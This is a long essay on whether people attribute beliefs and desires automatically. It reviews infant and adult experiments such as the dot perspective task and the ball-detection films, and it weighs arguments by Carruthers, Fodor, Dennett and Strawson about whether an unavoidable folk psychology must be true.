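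Some findings in this area have also failed to replicate. A study by Kerstin Ganglmayer and colleagues in several laboratories found that infants anticipated a moving thing's previous path rather than its goal. Another ManyBabies project, with 37 laboratories, did not replicate the earlier finding that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. A skill that appears at six months also need not be innate, since infants have by then watched people reach for things thousands of times. But the evidence for goal-reading comes from many more methods than the evidence for belief attribution, and from younger infants, who have had less time to learn.

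This supports only part of the reflex claim's fourth assertion, that the capacity to attribute beliefs and desires is innate. People probably have an innate tendency to attend to agents, and learn very early, if they need to learn it at all, to see what agents want. An innate concept of belief remains possible, but the infant experiments that once made it look likely have not held up well enough to establish it. An infant carried past the grocer's at ten past six might see that the woman is heading for the door without supposing that the woman thinks the shop is open.

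## How automatic attribution is in adults

Phillips et al. (2015), in *Reconsidering Automatic Theory of Mind*, ask whether working out what someone believes is more like multiplying 17 by 18, which takes most people some deliberate effort, or like seeing a human body in a dozen moving points of light, which takes none. The lights are lamps on a walker's joints, filmed in the dark. According to the reflex claim, working out beliefs is like seeing the walker. Adults can attribute beliefs when asked to, so psychologists have looked for signs that they also do it when they have no reason to.

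### What a test has to show

An automatic process is supposed to be unintended, fast, undemanding and hard to stop, but many processes have only some of these properties. An experienced driver changes gear with hardly any attention, but does so intentionally. A sudden bang makes people look round whether they want to or not, but it also breaks their concentration. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the properties go together so unreliably that psychologists should stop sorting mental processes into automatic and non-automatic ones. Evidence that people attribute beliefs quickly therefore doesn't show that they can't help doing it.

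In *Do you see what I see?*, Holland, Shin and Phillips (2021) call a process automatic only if a stimulus triggers it by itself and the person cannot inhibit it. They call a process spontaneous if it is fast and unconscious but depends on what the person is attending to or trying to do. The claim that attribution is a reflex holds only if attribution is automatic in this strict sense. If it is only spontaneous, people attribute beliefs without deciding to, but mainly when other people's thoughts matter to what they are doing. Someone who had stopped caring about others' beliefs might then attribute them less often.

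A good test of automatic attribution gives people no reason to think about anyone's mind, which is hard to arrange. In a 2007 study by Annie Wertz and Tamsin German, people read about a woman who was looking for her hair dryer and approached a drawer containing perfume. Readers tended to accept the wrong explanation that she wanted her perfume, as if they had inferred a desire from her movements without meaning to. But Phillips et al. point out that asking readers to judge explanations of her actions may itself have prompted the inference.

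### Shapes that chase one another

The most famous evidence that people see minds where there are none comes from a study Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published in 1944. They showed 34 undergraduates a cartoon, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They then asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in purely geometric terms. The others described living things, nearly always people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two shapes and the small triangle fought back.

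Heider and Simmel designed the film to suggest a story, and viewers had plenty of time to compose their answers. Some may have written about a bully because it was the shortest way to describe complicated movements. We also can't tell from a written story which parts the writer saw and which she added afterwards. In 2004 Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs reported on a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain who described the film in largely geometric terms, although her perception and her knowledge of social matters were otherwise intact. So it is possible to see the movements without seeing a story in them.

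Later researchers replaced the story with tasks that people can pass or fail. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl filled a screen with identical moving discs, one of which (the "wolf") pursued another (the "sheep"), and asked people to detect the chase. In some displays the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, while in others its heading could stray by up to 30 degrees to either side, or by 60, or more. People were good at detecting the chase when the wolf strayed by up to about 30 degrees, and much worse at 60.

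This limit is surprisingly narrow. If the wolf's heading is spread evenly over a range of θ either side of the sheep, on average sin θ/θ of its speed carries it towards the sheep, with θ in radians. That is 95 per cent at 30 degrees and 83 per cent at 60. A wolf that strays by up to 60 degrees will therefore catch a slow sheep quite efficiently, but people mostly fail to notice the pursuit. They seem to be responding to a visual cue, the directness of the approach, rather than reasoning about which disc is getting closer to which.

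Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl then showed that such cues affect people even when they would do better to ignore them. Participants steered a disc around a screen full of darts and tried not to touch any. All the darts moved at random, so no part of the screen was more dangerous than another. But in two quarters of the screen the darts kept turning to point at the disc, and in the other two they pointed at right angles to it. People spent less time in the quarters where the darts pointed at their disc. The researchers called this the wolfpack effect, because a crowd of shapes that keeps facing something appears to be hunting it.

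People responded to these displays without being asked to, the response depended on simple features of the display, and it influenced their behaviour even when it didn't help them. This is close to what the reflex claim describes, but people perceived that something was chasing them. To see a dart as hunting, a person needs some notion of a goal, but she doesn't need to suppose that the dart believes anything. None of these displays included a wolf that was mistaken about where the sheep was.

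### Beliefs nobody asked about

In 2006, Ian Apperly and colleagues directly tested whether adults track other people's beliefs automatically. Adults had to keep track of an object while watching films in which a woman came to have a false belief about where it was. At unpredictable moments, they had to respond to a statement about either where the object was or where the woman thought it was. They were slower to respond to the statements about her belief, though anyone who had been tracking it all along should have had both answers ready.

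To test whether statements about beliefs are simply harder to process, Apperly's group told other participants to keep track of what the woman thought. The difference disappeared, so the delay seems to be the time uninstructed participants needed to work out her belief once it came up.

Adam Cohen and Tamsin German objected that the films revealed the woman's belief before they revealed the object's location, so people might have worked out her belief automatically and then needed time to retrieve it from memory. When they shortened the interval, people answered quickly, and Cohen and German concluded that the inference had been automatic. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) reply in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that in the new films the woman put a marker on the wrong container just before the question. Viewers will naturally wonder why she did that,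 and her false belief is the explanation. They also cite a study in which people worked out an agent's beliefs and kept them in mind only if the context gave them some motive to.

That reply seems convincing, though Apperly is one of its authors, and it fits the rest of the evidence. Low and colleagues report that keeping track of beliefs often draws on attention and working memory, and that even holding someone else's belief in mind takes measurable effort. By these measures, attributing beliefs requires both prompting and effort. But a test that interrupts people with questions might miss a background process that never produces an answer, so other researchers looked for side effects of such a process.

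### Fifty milliseconds

Dana Samson, Apperly and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind, now usually called the dot perspective task, in 2010. In a typical trial, the word "YOU" appears on a screen, followed by the digit 2. "YOU" means the participant should answer from her own point of view. She then sees a picture of a room with a woman standing in the middle, shown in profile and facing the left-hand wall. One disc is on that wall and another is on the wall behind the woman. The participant sees two discs, which matches the digit, so she presses "yes".

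In another trial, everything is the same except that both discs are on the left-hand wall. The participant again sees two discs and presses "yes". If the woman in the picture (the avatar) were real, she would see both discs in this picture but only one in the first.

Suppose the participant took 650 milliseconds to answer in the first trial and 600 in the second. That difference alone shows nothing, because anyone's speed varies by more than that from moment to moment. Researchers therefore average over many trials of each kind and over many people. In the original experiment, the 16 participants were on average about 50 milliseconds slower when the avatar saw a different number of discs than they did. The question and the number of discs to count were the same, so something about the avatar must have slowed them down. Samson and her colleagues inferred that people had worked out, without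 being asked to, how many discs the avatar could see, and that the avatar's "one" then interfered with answering "two".

Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, set out the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's rival explanation. In her view, an avatar in profile draws the participant's attention to the wall it faces, as an arrow would, and the participant never thinks about what the avatar sees. Participants count the discs quickly if both are on that wall, but take longer if one is on the other wall because they have to shift their attention back. Both explanations therefore predict a delay on the same trials.

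Several groups then replaced the avatar with an arrow and found a similar delay. Perhaps people treated the arrow as an onlooker, but Vestner, Balsys and Over (2022), in *The self-consistency effect seen on the Dot Perspective Task*, produced the effect with a desk fan and attribute all of it to attention. Other researchers had shown that the delay persists when people have a second task or must answer quickly. Those findings were meant to show that people automatically attribute a view to the avatar, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations, since an arrow may direct attention just as effortlessly.

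Researchers have also tried changing what the avatar can see without changing the direction she faces. They put barriers between her and the discs, or gave her goggles that participants knew, from trying them on, to be clear or opaque. According to Gardner and Thorn, the delay appeared in some experiments only if the avatar could see the discs, and in others whether or not she could. *Spontaneous visual perspective-taking with constant attention cue* reports an experiment in which all the discs were where the avatar was looking, but a barrier could hide some of them from him. People were still slower when his view differed from theirs, which is hard to explain by the direction of his gaze alone. The delay disappeared when he sat with his back to them.

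The reflex claim requires that people keep attributing a mental state in spite of what they know, and the goggles experiments don't show this, whichever result is right. If the delay disappears once people know that the goggles are opaque, then they are attributing a view to the avatar, but the attribution depends on what they know. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, persists even when people know the lines are equal. If the delay persists when people know the avatar can't see, it resists knowledge as the illusion does, but then it is probably an effect of which way she is facing.

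To measure how much each explanation contributes, Holland and colleagues combined data on 1,381 people from 23 experiments, including some with arrows, barriers or blindfolds. The direction in which the avatar or object pointed had a large enough effect on people's speed to exceed that of what the avatar could see, which had a separate effect that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The effect of what the avatar could see was larger in experiments where participants sometimes had to answer from her point of view. Her view mattered in those experiments because participants might need it on the next trial. One would expect this of a spontaneous process but not of an automatic one, a distinction that O'Grady, Scott-Phillips and colleagues also drew from their own experiments in *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*.

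*Connecting the Dots*, a larger reanalysis of 4,063 people from 39 publications, is more negative. It concludes that problems to do with attention can largely explain the delay and that nobody should use the task in its current form to measure implicit theory of mind. This conclusion also matters outside the laboratory, because researchers had begun using the task to look for impairments in people with conditions such as schizophrenia and autism.

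Gardner and Thorn reversed the order, showing the room before the digit, so that people answered while looking at a digit in the middle of the screen and not at a figure facing one wall. Among 77 people, the delay shrank to about 15 milliseconds. Later experiments in the series showed that reversing the order also weakened the effect of arrows, as expected if attention caused much of the original delay. People still made more mistakes when the avatar's view differed from their own, but only if the task required them to switch between the two points of view. Gardner and Thorn attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between two answers when both are under consideration.

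The latest experiment on the task is compatible with a process that needs little prompting. Šarić, Ostojić and Legg (2025), in *The effect of social and non-social prompts on implicit mentalising*, suspected that the word "YOU" makes people think socially and draws their attention to the avatar. They gave one group that prompt and another group the word "NOW", with the colour of the letters indicating which discs to count. Both groups showed the delay, so the word "YOU" does not explain it. However, the experiment was not designed to test whether the delay comes from what the avatar sees or from the direction in which it points.

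Even if the delay does reflect what the avatar sees, seeing is simpler than believing, because a person can have false beliefs but can see only what is there. Low and colleagues add that people don't seem to register automatically how things look to someone else. A 6 seen from one side of a table looks like a 9 from the other, but in the studies they describe, people were no slower when someone across the table would read the numeral differently.

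### A ball behind a screen

An experiment by Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress, also in 2010, seemed to extend the result to false beliefs. Adults watched short films in which a cartoon Smurf stood by a table where a ball rolled about and sometimes went behind a small screen. The Smurf left, and the ball sometimes moved again while he was away. He then came back, the screen dropped, and participants pressed a key as fast as they could if the ball was there. The ball's presence was unrelated to what had happened earlier in the film, and the Smurf's belief about it could not help participants with the task.

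People spotted the ball faster when they expected it. When they had seen it roll away and didn't expect it, they were faster if the Smurf had left thinking it was behind the screen than if he too thought it had gone. His false belief appeared to help them see the ball, almost as if they partly believed it themselves.

Phillips et al. repeated this experiment three times, twice online and once in a laboratory, and found the same advantage each time. But when participants did expect the ball, they tended to be slower if the Smurf-like figure in the new films expected it too. If his belief sped them up when they didn't expect the ball, it should not have slowed them down when they did.

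The group therefore changed one thing at a time:

- They asked people to press the key when the ball was absent. A belief that the ball was there should now have been no help, but the pattern of response times stayed the same.
- They put up a wall so that the figure could never see the ball. The pattern was still there, although he had no basis for a belief about it.
- They removed a minor part of the procedure, an instruction to press another key when the figure left, which was there to check that people were paying attention. The pattern disappeared in one experiment and shrank by more than half in another.
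- They moved this attention check to a moment that was the same in every film. The pattern disappeared.
- They took out the figure altogether and had people press the key when a light bulb came on, at the moments when he would have left. The pattern came back.

Timing explained the effect. The figure had to leave at different points in the films to end up with different beliefs, so people had to press the first key at different times. Phillips et al. suggest that a recent key press slows the next one. In their last two experiments the figure was present, but the light bulb came on at times unrelated to what he believed. His belief now made no reliable difference, while each second of delay in the first key press slowed the next press by 10 to 12 milliseconds. They note that people may still track beliefs automatically, but that the experiments with these films had not shown it.

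El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues defended the original result with a good answer to part of this. In *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, they objected that removing or moving the attention check might have stopped people from watching the figure at the crucial moment. They kept the check where it was and made every event happen at the same time in every film, with Buzz Lightyear in place of the Smurf. Among 57 students, those who didn't expect the ball still saw it about 12 milliseconds sooner when Buzz expected it, though the uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 23 milliseconds. The students' own expectations made a difference of about 30 milliseconds. When questioned afterwards, they did not report consciously following what Buzz thought.

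This shows that timing can't fully explain the result. But the films with equal timing still differ in what the ball does. Buzz has to watch the ball leave to think it has gone, so the participant sees it leave once more than in the matching film where he thinks it is there. Someone who has seen the ball roll away twice may expect it a little less than someone who has seen it roll away once, whatever Buzz thinks. Putting a wall in front of Buzz would test whether the extra departure matters. When Phillips et al. tried a wall with the original timing, the results didn't change.

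Researchers have not agreed on how automatically adults attribute beliefs to others. Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of belief acquisition*, start from the view that a decade of research shows people can track beliefs automatically, and use the Kovács task to study the principles that govern this tracking. Kulke and Hinrichs (2021), in *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking*, wondered whether films were too dull to trigger this tracking, so they had people wear an eye-tracker while watching a live scene between two actors. They found no clear sign that the viewers' eyes anticipated what a mistaken person would do.

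### Squirrels, sand and other people's mistakes

The most recent experiments measure where people search rather than how fast they respond. Speiger, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence that altercentric biases in a continuous false belief task*, showed adults cartoons. In one, a squirrel buries a nut in the sand and the wind blows the nut to another spot. Sometimes the squirrel watched this happen and sometimes it had turned away. After a 20-second distraction, participants clicked where the nut was. If the squirrel's mistaken belief had affected them, their clicks should have drifted towards where it thought the nut was.

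In two studies with 113 and 157 people, the clicks drifted only among people who had already done another version of the task, in which they had to say where the squirrel would search, and had started with the false-belief stories. Everyone saw the same kinds of cartoon, but the squirrel's belief affected only people who had recently had a reason to think about it. Speiger and colleagues conclude that people process beliefs spontaneously but not automatically. Holland and colleagues had concluded the same about how people process what others see.

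Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, ran a similar test with a real second person and a ball buried in a trough of sand. In their first two studies, participants searched slightly too close to the ball's old position when the other person wrongly thought it was still there. The researchers expected a stronger effect if participants didn't know where the ball had gone, because they would then have no firm belief of their own to rely on. But when the researchers hid the move and recruited more people, they found no effect.

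*Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* reports another negative result, from films in which an agent put on either a see-through or an opaque blindfold before an object moved from one box to another.

A failure to find interference is weaker evidence against automatic attribution than it may appear. Samuel and colleagues point out that, on the most widely held account of mindreading, people store another person's belief separately from their own view of the world, labelled as that person's. Someone who did this perfectly could track other people's beliefs without ever searching in the wrong place herself. The dot task, the ball films and the searches in sand can detect tracking only if the other person's belief affects the participant's own responses. If it has no effect, either participants are not tracking the belief or they are tracking it and keeping it separate.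 Apperly's 2006 study doesn't have this problem, because people who had stored the belief separately should still have been able to report it quickly, and they could not.

Adults keep track of what others know even when they are just following a story. In ManyBabies 2, adults watched a film of a bear chasing a mouse. Nobody asked them to consider what the bear knew, but the bear's knowledge affected where they looked. This suggests that people need very little motivation to keep track. It doesn't show that they would do so while busy with something else, because these adults had nothing to do but follow the chase.

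### Asking people why

Experimenters design laboratory tasks so that other people's thoughts are irrelevant. In ordinary life those thoughts often matter, and people frequently ask each other why somebody did something. The psychologist Bertram Malle collected and classified large numbers of people's explanations of behavior, and described the results in his 2004 book *How the Mind Explains Behavior*. He found that people explain unintentional behavior, such as sneezing or tripping, by naming ordinary causes. When they explain an intentional action, well over half of their explanations give the person's reasons, meaning something she wanted, believed or valued. Most of the rest give background, such as her character, upbringing or situation.

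Speakers often leave out the words "believe" and "want". Someone might say that the woman crossed the road "because the grocer's stays open late", which gives her reason without mentioning what she believes or wants. But if the shop is shut, the speaker has to say that she *thought* it was open. Malle also found that people mention beliefs more often when they explain their own actions than when they explain other people's. These findings are good evidence that beliefs and desires are central to everyday explanation, at least among the English speakers he mostly studied. They are not evidence that people attribute beliefs and desires automatically, because tests of automaticity try to avoid prompts such as a request for an explanation.

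Most of the time, people don't ask why someone acted as they did, because nothing puzzling has happened. In *Do Apes Read Minds?*, Andrews (2012) argues that philosophers have mistaken one part of folk psychology for the whole of it. People do think about one another's beliefs and desires, but more often they rely on moods, personality, past behaviour, social roles and what is normal in the circumstances. A shopper expects the person ahead of her to go to the checkout before leaving, without having to consider what that person believes. Andrews lists several ways of predicting people, including from the situation, stereotypes, their traits and what one would do oneself. She holds that knowing someone's beliefs and desires is neither necessary nor sufficient to predict their behaviour accurately, and that even a person with a false belief may be predictable by other means.

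On Andrews's account, beliefs become more important when people try to explain behaviour they didn't expect. One of her examples is Sherlock Holmes, who learns that the respectable Neville St. Clair was last seen at the window of an opium den. St. Clair's character doesn't explain why he was there, so Holmes has to look for his reasons. This is compatible with Malle's account, since Andrews describes how people get by when things go as expected, while Malle describes what they say when someone wants to know why.

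An onlooker outside the grocer's at ten past six would almost certainly see at once that the woman was heading for the door. Perceiving that an agent has a goal is the part of attribution closest to a reflex. Researchers still dispute whether an onlooker who was thinking about something else would also register what the woman could see, and if people do this, the effect on them is small. The onlooker probably wouldn't think of the woman's belief that the shop is open until she pushed the door and it stayed shut. The onlooker might then think of it immediately and find it hard to think of anything else. The experiments show that attributing a specific belief usually takes a reason and some effort, but they don't show how easily someone who has a reason could resist doing it, because nobody has run them on people who think there are no beliefs.

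## Whether an unavoidable way of seeing must be true

Suppose the whole reflex claim is true. A neuroscientist who has concluded that there are no beliefs would still see the woman at the shop door as someone who thinks the shop is open, and so would everyone the neuroscientist persuades. This does not necessarily undermine the neuroscientist's conclusion, though it may seem to.

The philosopher William Lycan thinks nobody should accept eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires don't exist. In *Mental Fictionalism*, Wallace quotes Lycan's argument, which is modelled on G. E. Moore's defence of common sense. Lycan argues that it is more plausible that Granny wants a beer, and believes there is one under the sofa, than that all the philosophical premises of an argument to the contrary are true. So if an argument for eliminativism is valid, he thinks we should reject one of its premises.

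The reflex claim makes this argument weaker. An observation E changes the odds on a hypothesis H by the factor

P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

According to the reflex claim, Granny would almost certainly strike everyone as having a belief whether or not people have beliefs. The strength of everyone's conviction is therefore hardly evidence that people have them. For the same reason, nobody who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion takes the look of the lines as evidence that one is longer.

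Lycan could answer that he isn't relying on how Granny seems to him, because he has seen her get down on the floor and look under the sofa. But then his evidence is her behaviour, and he needs to argue that beliefs best explain it.

The conviction might still count as evidence because of how people came to have it. If creatures without beliefs would probably never have evolved an irresistible tendency to see beliefs in one another, then our tendency to do so is a reason to think we have beliefs.

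### Would natural selection favour a false psychology?

Peter Carruthers (1992) defends an argument of this kind in *The Case for Innate Knowledge*. He treats folk psychology as a body of innate beliefs, perhaps thousands of generalisations, such as that people usually believe what they see. Creatures that act on their beliefs tend to succeed only when those beliefs are true or nearly true. A traveller who is slightly wrong about the direction of an oasis may still come within sight of it, and one who is completely wrong may stumble on another, but such luck does not last over many generations. Natural selection should therefore have left us with innate beliefs that are at least approximately true.

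An eliminativist will point out that this argument assumes that creatures act on beliefs. She could restate the argument in terms of whatever inner states guide behaviour, but she would then have to explain how a wrong account of those states could have been so useful.

Carruthers discusses two cases that might help her. Ducklings treat the first moving thing they see as their mother, even if it is a human. And people might conceivably be born believing that a certain plant is magical, when it actually contains a powerful medicine. He answers that the ducklings' assumption usually works because the first moving thing they see is nearly always their mother, and that the belief about the plant would help only where the plant grew. Folk psychology has to work in almost any environment, whatever the local customs, and he finds it hard to see how it could do so unless it were true.

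He does allow that perception can be useful and often wrong. Suppose that being caught by a predator costs an animal C and that running away for nothing costs it c. If p is the probability that a rustle in the grass is a predator, running pays when

pC > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(C + c).

If being caught is 100 times as bad as running needlessly, the animal should run whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 per cent, and most of its alarms may be false. Carruthers thinks that innate beliefs avoid this problem because nobody needs them in a hurry. But according to the reflex claim, attribution is fast and much like perception, so it could easily err in the same way.

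Errors of this kind give eliminativists only limited support. Animals probably would not have evolved to see predators everywhere in a world that had none. A bias towards false alarms could explain why people once thought the sea was angry, but not how they could be wrong every time they attribute beliefs and desires to one another.

The magical plant is a better model for her. Sick people who eat it recover, as they expected to, though their explanation is false. Navigators on every ocean have likewise found their position for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. Carruthers is right that a false theory is less likely to succeed the more varied the circumstances in which people use it. In a 2009 survey, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection had favoured, and the only good candidates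 they found were people's mildly flattering illusions about themselves. Still, to survive, people need only accurate expectations about what others will do. The wide success of folk psychology is strong evidence that it follows some real regularity in human behaviour, but weaker evidence about what inside people produces that regularity.

Carruthers's argument also depends on the generalisations being innate. The infant experiments have not established that even the concept of belief is innate. Leslie thinks it is, but he does not claim that babies also have a theory of belief.

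### Fodor's appointment

The success of folk psychology may be evidence for it whether or not any of it is innate. Jerry Fodor, who thought that losing beliefs and desires would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in human history, made this case in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. In his example, a stranger in Arizona phones him in New York and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight, and on Tuesday both men are at the airport. Folk psychology let the stranger predict this from what Fodor said on the phone. If Fodor weren't there, the stranger would suspect a problem with the airline before he doubted folk psychology. Physicists have an excellent theory of how medium-sized objects move, but in practice it doesn't help predict where Fodor's body will be on Tuesday.

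Scientists reason this way about electrons. A theory that keeps making specific and surprising predictions is probably at least roughly true, because otherwise its success would be an enormous coincidence. The weakness of the argument is that a theory can succeed because of one part while another part is false. Newton's estimate of the speed of sound was about 15 per cent too low. Laplace corrected it by allowing for the heat air gives off when compressed, which he thought was a fluid called caloric. Physicists still used his correction after they had stopped believing in caloric.

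The question is therefore which parts of folk psychology are responsible for its success. For Fodor's remark on the phone in New York to lead to his arrival in Arizona on Tuesday, something in him has to last from the call until then, carry information about a time and a place, and guide many different movements, such as buying a ticket and finding a taxi. These properties are much of what people mean by a belief and an intention.

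But beliefs may not be the only reason these predictions succeed. As Andrews pointed out, people often predict one another from habits, roles and circumstances instead. They also work to make themselves predictable. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a man who orders a two-egg mushroom omelet, French bread and a half bottle of white Burgundy. He might have been satisfied with something less exact before he spoke, but having declared a desire for this meal, and being a man of his word, he now has an interest in getting exactly that. Similarly, Fodor is easy to predict partly because, having said three o'clock, he arranges his day to make it true. Planets don't act to make astronomers' predictions come true. Even so, Fodor can keep his word only if something in him keeps track of what he said.

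### The Martian and the stockbroker

Dennett went further than Fodor in one respect, since he held that having beliefs consists in being predictable in a certain way. He described three ways to predict a thing's behavior. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe given its situation and past, what it ought to want, and what it would be rational for it to do. According to Dennett, anything we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

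This seems to count too many things as having beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, and it would behave exactly as predicted. Dennett therefore required the intentional stance to give us something that the physical stance does not. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains how this reply leads to a new objection. Martians clever enough to predict everything human beings do from physics alone would no more need the intentional stance for us than we need it for a lectern. Whether we had beliefs would then seem to depend on how clever our observers were.

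Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett answers that the Martians would be overlooking "something perfectly objective". They watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors, and they correctly predict each movement of his fingers as he dials and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with his other hand, worded the order differently or asked a colleague to place it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians can correctly predict each of these cases too, but they end up with only a long list of physically different events. A human onlooker who knows that the broker wants to buy the shares can see at once what the events have in common, and can also predict that he will look for another phone if the line is dead.

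In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen next. They overhear a woman on the telephone say that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the motions of an immense number of particles in the car, the driver, the shop and the traffic. The human's success will look like magic to the Martian unless it discovers the intentional stance.

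In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers the objection that the pattern is only a shortcut for creatures who can't do the physics. He offers a way of measuring patterns that doesn't depend on who is looking. He printed pictures of alternating black and white bars, each made of 900 dots, and had a computer add varying amounts of random noise. Transmitting such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett proposes that the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer bits, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

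Information theory gives the length of the best possible description. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, then apart from the few bits needed to describe the bars, the picture takes on average

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

The description takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, and about 730 if 25 per cent are wrong. At 25 per cent the pattern is still there, but using it saves far fewer bits. If half the dots are wrong, the description takes 900 bits and the bars have gone. A Martian with unlimited time would not need the shorter description, but it would still be available.

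The argument succeeds against the charge that beliefs exist only in the observer's mind. It also explains how folk psychology can have many exceptions and still describe something real. Dennett notes that in chess, the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine in ten of an opponent's legal moves, which is far from perfect but very useful.

But people may mean more by "belief" than a pattern in behaviour. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are real enough to calculate with, though nobody could find one by cutting an object open. He also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same person, with no further fact to settle which was right. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, recounts Dennett's example of a robot called Sally, whose program works very differently from the mind of a woman called Mary. Since we can predict Sally's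 actions by ascribing Mary's beliefs to her, Dennett credits both with the same beliefs. Anyone who thinks a belief is a particular state that causes a person's actions will say that Dennett is no longer talking about beliefs.

Stich also complains that Dennett tries to make ordinary mental notions respectable and then, barely a page later, calls himself an eliminative materialist about them. Stich charitably reads Dennett as replacing the messy notions people actually have with tidier ones that serve the same purposes. If so, an eliminativist could accept all the patterns and still say there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

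### States that play a role

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that to believe something is to be in a state that plays a certain role. This requires more than a pattern in behaviour but less than sentences in the brain. In the example of the woman, the state arises when she sees lights in the shop window, combines with her desire for milk to send her across the road, and ends when the door doesn't open. Neuroscientists may discover what plays this role, but they are unlikely to discover that nothing does, because we can already observe that her behaviour changes with the information she gets.

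Churchland's parody about the alchemist shows how this argument can be attacked. Something does play the role that the alchemist describes as being "ensouled by mercury", but we still deny that metals have souls, because alchemists meant more by the phrase than that role. The eliminativist therefore has to say what people mean by "belief" beyond the role it plays, and show that nothing fits that further meaning.

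William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon tried to do this in the same year. They argued that people treat beliefs as separate causes. Suppose the woman who wants milk also has a letter to post, and knows there is a postbox outside the shop. Most people would say she might have crossed for the milk alone, even though the letter was also a good reason. But in some models of how brain cells store information, every item is spread over all the connections, and every response uses all of them. If her brain works like that, there may be no fact about which belief made her cross.

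Frances Egan replies in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* with a comparison like Chomsky's. She argues that such models might fail to support folk psychology without showing it to be false, just as quantum physics does not show that there are no tables. Carruthers expects that people would respond similarly if psychologists found that their work did not need the notion of belief.

Jackson and Pettit's argument seems stronger to me, because the roles they describe require so little of the brain. People could learn that the milk and the letter had no separate effects, conclude that it was both, and go on talking about what the woman believed. But Egan's comparison works only if what people mean by "belief" doesn't include being a separate cause, and nobody has settled whether it does.

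### Attitudes that no theory could dislodge

P. F. Strawson offered a reason to think that such disputes make no difference to how people live. In "Freedom and Resentment", a lecture published in 1962, he asked what would happen if we became convinced that determinism is true. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if he did it on purpose, but you resent it only if you think he meant to or didn't care. We can sometimes take what Strawson called an objective attitude and see a person as someone to manage or cure. We do this with people who are severely disturbed, and we can do it with anyone for a while, as a relief from the strains of involvement. But Strawson found it practically inconceivable that a theoretical conviction could make us live that way all the time.

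Strawson was writing about responsibility, not answering eliminativists. But resentment and gratitude involve ideas about what the other person intended and knew, so people who could not give up these attitudes could hardly stop attributing mental states. His examples also fit the finding that adults work out what others believe mainly when they have some reason to, as they nearly always do in a friendship or a quarrel.

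The obvious objection is that people may be unable to stop seeing others this way without being justified in doing so. Someone may be unable to shake off a terror of harmless spiders, but that does not make the spiders dangerous. Strawson thought that it makes sense to ask for a justification within our practice of resenting and thanking one another, as when we ask whether a man was pushed before we blame him, but not for a justification of the practice as a whole. He added that if we could choose whether to keep the practice, we could choose rationally only by weighing what human life would gain and lose. Those gains and losses might give us an excellent reason to keep it, but they would not give us a reason to think that anyone has intentions.

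The theoretical question would also matter in practice. A carpenter who can't help seeing one Müller-Lyer line as longer can still cut both boards by the ruler. Similarly, judges who became convinced that there are no intentions might still see malice in a defendant's face but change the questions they put to a jury. Strawson's argument is about what people would keep feeling, and people often overrule their feelings when a decision is important enough.

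### Keeping the talk and dropping the belief

If people can't stop talking and thinking in terms of beliefs, perhaps an eliminativist can treat the practice as a story, a view philosophers call fictionalism. Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, distinguishes denying that beliefs exist from recommending that people stop mentioning them. A fictionalist does only the first. Some fictionalists claim that ordinary talk of beliefs was a kind of fiction all along. Others say that people have been making false statements and should from now on make the same remarks without meaning them literally.

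Joyce describes two ways of doing this. In the first, "Mary believes that it is raining" is short for "According to folk psychology, Mary believes that it is raining", which can be true even if there are no beliefs. Folk psychology doesn't have to be written down or mention Mary for this to work. Einstein's theory doesn't mention the star 66 Tauri, but together with observations it has consequences for that star's light. Similarly, folk psychology has consequences for Mary once we see her put up an umbrella. In the second, a speaker who says that Mary believes it is raining only pretends to assert it, just as a storyteller only pretends to assert that a pumpkin turned into a coach.

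One difficulty is that talk of beliefs doesn't feel like fiction. Wallace observes that if you say Superman wears blue tights and someone replies that he has gathered everybody in blue tights and Superman is not among them, you see at once that you were speaking of a story. You have no such realization if you say Joe believes there is beer in the fridge and someone replies that he has found no beliefs in Joe's brain. Wallace answers that people also speak of sunsets without noticing any pretence. Joyce adds that make-believe is distinguished by a readiness to drop it when the matter becomes serious, which people may have without being aware of it. An eliminativist who still has the reflex could meet this condition, since she could see the woman as believing that the shop is open and still say, if pressed, that strictly speaking nobody believes anything.

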